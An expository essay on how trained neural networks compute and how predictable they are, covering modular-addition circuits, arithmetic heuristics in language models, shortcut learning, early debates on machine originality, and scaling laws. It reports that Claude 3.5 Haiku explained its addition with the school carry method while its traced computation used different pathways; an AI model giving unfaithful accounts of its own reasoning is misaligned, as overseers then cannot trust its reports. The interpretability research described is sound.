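Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

As before, k sets how a circle spaces the numbers. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 whatever the two numbers are. With k = 1, the Pizza gives it 0.999 if the numbers are neighbours but only 0.03 if they are 29 apart. The Pizza network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the Clock network reached 100% with the same number. Both networks were 100% accurate when intact, so nobody could have told them apart by their accuracy.

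The designer has some influence over which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that controls how far attention can depart from equal weights. As they increased it, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher setting. But this applies only to networks that arrange the numbers in circles, which 34% of the one-layer networks did, along with 6% to 12% of those with two, three or four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers did not work out how these networks added.

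*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza differ less than they seem. It re-examines a Pizza network and finds units that respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, much like the units in a Clock network. It describes both networks as using approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Each group of units narrows down the answer in a similar way.

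Whether the two networks follow the same rule depends on how much detail the description includes. Either way, Pinker and Prince's third possibility seems to fit best. The networks' parts have clear meanings, but a person writing a program for addition would be unlikely to start by averaging points on a circle.

### How language models do arithmetic

Findings from a network trained only on modular addition may generalise poorly to language models, which learn arithmetic from examples scattered through ordinary text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) examined four language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found neither a general method for subtraction nor a memorised list of answers.

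Instead, they found many units that each respond to a simple pattern. One unit in the smaller Llama 3 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to a property of one of the numbers, such as being even. No single unit computes the answer, 158, which gets the highest score because many units each contribute a little to it. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's performance, and 91% of these fitted one of the researchers' pattern types. Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics".

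To check that the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all the units of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. Several patterns support each answer, so a complete failure would have been surprising. When they instead chose the units separately for each problem, switching off 25 per layer brought the accuracy of another model, Pythia, close to zero.

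The problems that the model got wrong matched more of its heuristic units, on average, than the problems it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the mistakes. On those problems, the units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. If a written procedure for subtraction gives a wrong answer, a reader can find the faulty step, but the model's mistakes come from slightly too little combined support for the correct answer and not from any single step.

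Unlike the grokking networks, which replaced memorised answers with a proper algorithm, Pythia kept its heuristics throughout training. They were already the main mechanism in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, after 23,000 updates, and they developed gradually until training ended at 143,000.

There are two reasons not to generalise too far from this. Nikankin and colleagues defined the pattern types themselves after looking at the units, so they could have missed an organisation that people don't readily recognise. The models also read a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes transformers studied by Quirke and Barez that split the addition of long numbers into parallel streams, one per digit, which is much closer to the method taught in schools. How a designer divides numbers into tokens may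 therefore influence whether a model learns something like that method.

### One sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model. This network is easier to read because its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers traced how these features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding signals in the original model.

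They found two pathways that operate at the same time:

1. One pathway handles approximate size. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces a sum near 92.
2. The other handles the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produces a sum ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is only 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away.

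The model's answer is exact even though its estimate of the sum is approximate. If the model simply chose the number with the right last digit that was nearest to its estimate, it would be correct whenever the estimate was less than 5 away from the true sum. For a true sum of 95, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, so we would expect occasional errors of exactly ten. But the model combines many graded signals, so its real errors may not follow this pattern.

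When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They also traced how it computed the answer in that conversation and found the same two pathways, neither of which carries a 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. Designers therefore cannot rely on a model's own explanation of how it solves a problem.

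The word "heuristic" suits the approximate pathway better than the last-digit pathway, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The feature for this fact was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model also used the 6-plus-9 feature to predict when a period of astronomical measurement would end. A collection of heuristics can thus include exact facts that the model applies in many settings.

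Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. Their readable network also does not perfectly reproduce the original. The models in both studies of arithmetic date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may add differently.

### A hundred runs with the same score

A heuristic does the most harm when it works throughout the training data but fails elsewhere. Researchers call this shortcut learning, meaning that the network relies on a pattern that usually gives the right answer but is not what the designer wanted it to learn.

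McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much this varies between training runs. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the training examples. On a standard test, whose examples came from the same source as the training data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93% of the questions on average.

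The researchers then tested the runs on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It gives the right answer for "The tourists by the actor called the authors" and "The tourists called the authors", and the runs got nearly all such pairs right. In the pairs below, the first sentence does not imply the second, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

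| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score for this type | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

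A program that applied the shortcut as a fixed rule would score 0% on every row, and one that analysed the grammar correctly would score 100%. Most runs did neither. Even the best scores were only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and every run failed almost completely on the passive sentences in the last row. The runs relied on the shortcut to different degrees, which also varied with the type of sentence, so it would be too generous to say that some had learned grammar while others had learned the shortcut.

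McCoy and colleagues suspect that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, so small accidents of training determine which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), fits this explanation. They grouped the same 100 networks by basin, a region of low loss, and the groups almost exactly matched the division between networks that handled the difficult sentences relatively well and those that failed on them.

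A designer who trained BERT once and checked only the standard score could not have told which kind of network had resulted. McCoy and colleagues suggest either building stronger preferences into the network or adding training examples on which the shortcuts fail.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict almost perfectly without acquiring the law that produced its data. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also applies to other problems: the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

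In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples for this, but this transformer predicted the forces poorly.

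They next used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity that the network's predictions implied. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. When the researchers gave another model the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, the search recovered the correct law each time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on separate heuristics for different tasks. The evidence that it lacks a single law is stronger than the evidence that it uses these heuristics. The search always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow none, so the five formulas it returned need not be laws that the network uses.

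Experiments with the board game Othello give a clearer idea of what such a network might learn. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves, and about 90% of the moves the networks ranked first were legal. When they trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the board it produced frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The original training rewarded only predicting the next move, and an incomplete picture of the board can be enough for that.

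*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to learn Newton's law to choices in the experiment, so the failure does not show that transformers cannot learn the law. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the network's starting weights indicated which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. Training recovered this order only partly. Even a circular orbit appeared in the network's internal signals as a fuzzy cloud, from which it would be hard to calculate distances.

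Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they shortened the stretch of past positions that the network could use. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

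The acceleration comes from gravity, so calculating something like force is useful to a network given only recent positions. A network given a long stretch of positions can continue the curve instead. Liu and colleagues report that the network given the short stretch formed internal representations of force.

Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits than the earlier ones, with one planet moving around a fixed sun, and their networks were not language models. Still, the experiment shows that a designer who knows what distinguishes two procedures can sometimes choose which one a network learns without writing either. Liu and colleagues had the advantage of already knowing Newton's law.

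### Who wrote it, and can it change?

These findings make it easier to compare a learned procedure with a programmer's fixed rule and a person's rule of thumb.

| | Fixed rule | A person's heuristic | Procedure in a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | A programmer writes it | A person learns or invents it | Training produces it from the designer's data, loss and architecture |
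| Whether people can read it | Yes, in the code | Usually, if the person can state it | Only in part, after laborious analysis |
| Outside familiar cases | It makes the same error wherever the rule is wrong, and a reader can often foresee it | It may fail, but the person may notice | It may fail despite a high test score, and differently from run to run |
| What changes it | Someone edits the code | The person revises or drops it | Further training, or direct changes to the weights |

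The last row shows why the word "heuristic" can mislead. A person who tries "add ed" on an unfamiliar verb can treat the result as provisional, but a network's heuristics are fixed once training stops. A version of BERT that relies on shared words, for example, will keep relying on them however many times it gives the wrong answer. A correction in the prompt may change a language model's next reply, but it does not change the weights.

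Further training may not remove a heuristic either. A shortcut that gives the right answer throughout the training data, unlike "goed", causes no errors for training to correct. Weight decay can still sometimes replace one solution with another, as in grokking, but usually the designer has to find cases where the shortcut fails and add them to the data.

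## If a network is a deterministic program, how can it surprise its author?

The objection that a machine can do only what people put into it is older than electronic computers. In the 1830s, Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that he never finished. Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator* (1843), wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people know how to order it to do. She still expected people to learn from it. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she adds that arranging formulas for the machine would show many subjects in a new light.

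Her remark combines two claims. The first is that the orders determine the result, which is true of a neural network once its weights, input and any random choices are fixed. The second is that whoever gives the orders knows what the result will be. This was not true of Kirov and Cotterell, who built their past-tense network without knowing that it would answer "drooled" for "drawl".

### Turing's reply

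Alan Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, answered Lovelace by saying that machines frequently surprised him. He admitted that this was largely because he had calculated too little or too carelessly. But he thought the view that machines cannot surprise us rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

Turing's discussion of learning machines is harder to dismiss than such surprises, which a critic could attribute to the author's haste. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could imitate an adult in conversation, and proposed writing a much simpler "child" program and teaching it instead. The teacher would often know little about what was happening inside the machine, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast,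 the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

That fairly describes the people who train neural networks, including the part about prediction. Corkery and colleagues could not read their networks' weights, but accuracy on the training verbs hardly varied from run to run.

Turing also considered how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the complete rules stay the same, and learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. In a neural network, the formula for updating the weights stays the same throughout training, while the weights change.

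He also distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault. An error of conclusion is a false output, such as "drooled", from a machine that is working properly.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes a related remark by Turing, that someone could choose a machine's experiences so that they built up a structure decided in advance. Turing regarded this as cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Lovelace would then be right, because training would be a roundabout way of writing the program. The designers of a large network can rarely cheat like this, because they choose the data without knowing which weights they want.

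### The checkers program

In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had much the same argument in the journal *Science*, this time with a working example. Samuel, who worked at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. Programs of this kind give each position a score such as

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is a feature of the position, such as the lead in pieces or the number of available moves, and each w is how much that feature counts. According to Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program received the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features. It did not receive the correct weights, or even whether each feature should count for or against a player. After 8 or 10 hours of play, it could play better than the person who wrote it.

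Suppose one move wins a piece but loses three available moves, while another wins nothing but gains two available moves. If a piece counts for 4 and an available move for 1, the scores are 1 and 2, so the program chooses the second move. If a piece counts for 6 instead, the scores are 3 and 2, and it chooses the first. Someone who knows the formula but not the learned weights cannot predict which move the program will choose.

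Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited such programs as evidence that machines can be original and escape their makers' full control. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but worried that they would understand it too late, because machines work faster than people can follow. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

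Samuel replied that September in a piece that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* excerpts. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel and Wiener hardly disagreed about what the program did. Samuel's claim is true, since the learned weights did follow from his rules, but it is true of every program and doesn't help anyone predict the next move. Wiener's argument requires only that nobody works out the consequences of the rules in time. An essay in The American Scholar that takes Lovelace's side describes the computer as preserving people's thoughts in executable form. This description fits Samuel's program less well than it fits a program whose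 author chose the weights, because nobody had thought of the learned weights before Samuel's program found them.

Wiener's example was still modest. Beating the author is not a very high standard, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a history of computer checkers that describes Samuel's program as a respectable player that easily beat novices, but whose fame gave people the false impression that the game was solved. Wiener himself noted that such programs played the endgame clumsily and could only reweight the factors people had given them. A network with hidden units can form its own features, as the family-tree network did, so its designer has even less information than Samuel had for predicting what it will learn.

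Samuel still held his view in 1981, when he drafted comments in which he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and expected computers to make a very large positive contribution. But even if the outcome is harmless, that isn't evidence that anyone predicted it.

### Running a program and predicting it

Anyone with the code can find out what a deterministic program does with a particular input by running it. Predicting the result, in a more useful sense, means working out the result, or some important fact about it, with much less effort than running the program takes.

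Some networks' outputs can be predicted without running the program. With a step size of 0.01, the formula of Saxe and colleagues closely approximates the two-weight network's output after 400 updates, without calculating the updates one by one. Nanda and colleagues' trained network adds modulo 113, so anyone can predict, without using its weights, that it will answer 17 to 60 + 70. The second prediction requires knowing what the network was supposed to learn and that it did learn it.

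Observing a program's outputs may not help much in predicting new ones. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. At two seconds each, collecting every output would take more than 600 million years. Turing could have worked out any output because he had the program. A network's designer also has the program, including the weights, but may have no quicker way to find its output than to run it.

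Some people argue that no quicker method can exist. One argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation about properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs "goed". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has the property. Some writers on AI safety appeal to this kind of limit, called undecidability, as in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

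However, the theorem covers arbitrary programs, including ones that may run forever. A fixed network performs a fixed number of steps on each input, and it has a finite number of possible inputs because computers store numbers with limited precision, so in principle somebody could test them all. A network that takes 16 binary digits as input has only 65,536 cases. But a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, so for most networks testing every input is impossible in practice. The theorem is more relevant to a language model that writes and runs programs, since those programs can be arbitrary.

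In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit therefore behaves in one of two ways, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They proved that checking whether such a network can break a given condition is NP-complete. No known method for problems of this class is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

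This describes the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check. Katz and colleagues built a checker that skips most of the combinations, and used it on networks of 300 units designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved some of the conditions they tested and found inputs that broke others. The difficulty also comes from proving something about all inputs at once, since calculating the output for one input takes little computation.

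Stephen Wolfram coined the term "computational irreducibility" for the idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to work through every step. He conjectures that many systems are like this, including some with very simple rules. Nobody has proved it for neural networks in general, and it is false of the two-weight network. The training of a large network might be irreducible in full detail, but researchers could still predict the average loss, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Researchers have to measure how often such predictions succeed, because these theorems do not settle it.

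### When the same program gives different answers

In practice, a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, because it often picks its tokens at random, as microgpt picks letters. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the chance of picking it 20 times in a row is about 12%. Developers introduce this variation on purpose and can remove it by fixing the random seed or always taking the most probable token. Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, since there are probably many satisfactory ways to behave and a random search is a reasonable way to find one.

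Training can be unpredictable without any randomness, because it may be extremely sensitive to its settings. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a tiny network with slightly different step sizes for its two layers, and mapped which combinations made training converge and which made it diverge. The border between them stayed intricate even when he magnified it more than ten-billion-fold. Near the border, a very small change in a step size can decide whether training works. A cautious designer can avoid most of this problem by choosing step sizes far from the border, where small changes don't affect the outcome. The map shows only whether training succeeds, not what a successful network learns.

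The order in which a computer adds rounded numbers can make training runs differ, and it also affects finished networks. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds the result to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more figures, so the differences are much smaller.

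Thinking Machines Lab (2025) explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* how this affects people who use a language model over the internet. The server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The company asked a Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. They were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which most said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and a few said "New York City". A tiny rounding difference was presumably enough to change which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranked first.

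When the company rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. Repeatable answers make errors easier to reproduce and investigate, but they don't make an answer easier to predict before the first run.

### The Lovelace Test

*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) turned Lovelace's objection into a test of machine creativity. A program passes if it produces something that its designer cannot explain, even with time to study the program. The program must be able to repeat the process that produced the output, which rules out lucky hardware faults. The surprises that Turing attributed to his own hasty calculations would not pass, because he could have explained them with more care.

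Whether a network passes the test depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. A designer can always list the weights and arithmetic that led to an output. If that is enough, no network can pass. Riedl (2014), who proposed a replacement in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test*, reports a similar criticism, that anyone with the resources to build a program also has the resources to explain what it does.

The test is too easy to pass if an explanation has to be one that a person can follow. Lindsey and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain most of the answers they examined from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and many of those were presumably ordinary. "Drooled" might also pass, although it is just a mistake. The test therefore measures how well people understand a program at a given time rather than how creative the program is. A program could stop passing because researchers invented better tools for studying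 it, even if its behavior stayed the same.

### Who is responsible for a surprise?

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be cases where nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if that person could foresee and control them. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it encounters after leaving the factory, so neither the maker nor the operator may have enough control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

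The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) considers the similar case of an agent that changes its own programming, and whether it could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. A network whose weights are fixed before release is an easier case, because the maker can test the version that people will use. Testing will not reveal every error, but the maker decides how much to test and whether the results are good enough.

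A common reply to Matthias is that makers can answer for kinds of failure without foreseeing each output. The owner of a dog that has bitten people cannot predict whom it will bite next, but can keep it on a lead. Likewise, a developer who has read McCoy and colleagues cannot tell which sentences a new copy of BERT will misjudge, but knows that it may rely on shared words, and can test for this, warn users or keep the network away from decisions where such an error would be harmful. Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, adds that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, and not just on the technology.

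I find this reply convincing for known weaknesses, but less so for a kind of failure that nobody has described before. In that case, the developer knew at most that unknown failures were possible. That may still be enough to require a way of stopping the system and somebody with the time and information to use it. Wiener's bottle manufacturer could have switched off his machines at any point, but he did not find out that he needed to until the warehouse was full.

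## What can be predicted before a network is trained?

Before spending months training a large language model, a company can train many small models and extrapolate from them to predict how the large one will turn out. The large model's loss is easiest to forecast this way. It is harder to forecast its scores on particular tasks or when during training it will gain a particular ability.

### Loss

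Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that their loss on new text followed simple curves. When a model had plenty of data and training time, so that only its number of weights N held it back, the loss was approximately

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

A scaling law is a fitted formula, like this one, that relates loss or performance to model size, data or computation. Under this formula, doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. A network's shape mattered much less than its size. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

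Kaplan and colleagues fitted a similar formula for computation, with an exponent of 0.05, which means that ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies that fit the same kind of curve and reports about the same exponent for nearly all of them.

These curves cannot continue for ever, because they eventually approach zero and no model can predict every next word with certainty. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

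L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights.

Their constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the results from a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding one exponent to two decimal places had made the fit much worse. Their own fit is

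L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer wants to forecast the loss of a model with 70 billion weights, more than four times as many as any model in the fit, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 5,900, so the second term is 482.01/5,900, or about 0.08. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658 gives about 27,700, so the third term is about 0.075. Adding both terms to the floor gives a forecast of 1.97. The table compares this with three other models.

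| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| Medium example | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

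A loss of 2.53 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%. At 1.97 this rises to 14%, and at the floor it would be 16%.

Training Gopher and Chinchilla took similar amounts of computation (roughly 6 × N × D operations each). According to the formula, most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted from smaller models that a network a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same amount of computation. They trained Chinchilla to test this prediction, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

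Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice, based on curves that also fitted well. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about threefold. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule however much data a model received. Their results for small amounts of data in effect came from partway through a long run, before the learning rate had fallen, and so looked worse than they should have. Kaplan and colleagues also relied on smaller models. Several of the largest models that followed, including GPT-3 and Gopher, were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. A scaling law can therefore predict loss well and still lead a designer to choose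 the wrong balance between model size and data.

The best-known forecast of a single model's loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is computation and c is the minimum loss, to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this formula, and no results from the run itself, to predict the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code with high accuracy. OpenAI had developed training methods that behave predictably across model sizes because it could not tune such a large run by trial and error. It did not publish GPT-4's size or the amount of computation, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

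Other extrapolations have worked less well. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to only the lower-computation runs in the original data, then predicted runs with up to 50 times as much computation. The predictions were noticeably less accurate than those from a fit to all the runs, and they got worse as the gap in computation grew. Li and Maddison's formula, which models a simplified training process and accounts for batch size, did better at up to 1,000 times the computation, though on models of no more than 2 billion weights.

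One likely difficulty is that the trend bends. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in the relationship between computation and the lowest achievable loss, so projections from very small models differ from those from larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, since different ranges can have different slopes.

### Scores on particular tasks

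A developer can't tell from a forecast loss of 1.97 whether the model will be able to add. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that large models have a predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion weights and 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day. All-or-nothing scoring may explain some of the jump, but a developer who needs to know the score still has to predict it.

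OpenAI forecast a smoother quantity from which it could calculate the score. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, fell approximately as a power of computation. In an invented example, suppose this average is 2.3 for a small model, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%, and falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in computation. The typical pass rate then rises to 20%, 32% and 45% over the next three increases.

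OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-4 before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It had left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were very accurate for the group it plotted and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. The method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because nobody can extrapolate from a pass rate too low to measure. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave Hindsight Neglect, the task about bets, as an example.

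Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing public models instead of training new ones. Developers get different amounts of ability from the same computation, so no single curve relating ability to computation fits all their models. The researchers summarised each model's abilities in a few numbers and assumed that families of models differ only in how efficiently computation raises those numbers. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly then followed smooth S-shaped curves, which the researchers could predict from small models. They also report using simpler tests to predict precisely how well models such as GPT-4 act as agents. To make such a prediction before training, someone would first have to forecast the model's scores on the simpler tests.

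Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stay at chance until the loss falls below a certain level. They point out that a developer could combine such a threshold with a scaling law to estimate the model size and amount of training data needed to reach it. If the threshold were 2.13 on the scale of the table above, 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens would be enough. However, this method requires that someone has already seen a model cross the threshold, and Du and colleagues caution that past trends may not apply to larger models.

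It is harder to predict a score when every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss than models that see only a few examples in a prompt, and more fine-tuning examples move the starting point further. For a given number of examples, the researchers describe the score with a line that is flat and then rises:

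score = b + a × max(T − L, 0)

L is the model's loss on ordinary text, b is the score before any improvement, a is the steepness of the rise and T is the loss at which it begins. They then fit a second formula to how T changes with the number of fine-tuning examples n:

T(n) = k(log n)^α + c

Extending this curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt predicts when models will start to improve without fine-tuning.

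Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. Their forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, and often much closer. Some forecasts used models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold, which is still a much smaller extrapolation than OpenAI's thousandfold one. An error of 0.1 can matter a good deal. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss from 2.13 to 2.03 takes almost nine times the computation, although losses on different training texts are not strictly comparable. Stronger models had already improved on all four tests, so Snell and colleagues were predicting known results.

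### The order of learning

The order in which a network learns things can be easier to predict than the timing. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) repeatedly tested small language models on 67 points of English grammar as they trained. Each test consisted of 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as the acceptable "Galileo had talked to Bell" and the unacceptable "This car had talked to Bell". A network got a pair right if it gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The researchers then correlated one network's 67 scores with another's to see whether both did well and badly on the same points.

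Four networks that differed only in their random seed had very similar strengths from early in training. A larger network of the same type learned at a different pace, but its scores correlated above 0.9 with a small one's when both had the same overall performance. Correlations with finished models from other developers, some with different architectures, were between 0.6 and 0.8. The choice of training text made more difference than the seed, but this difference shrank as training went on.

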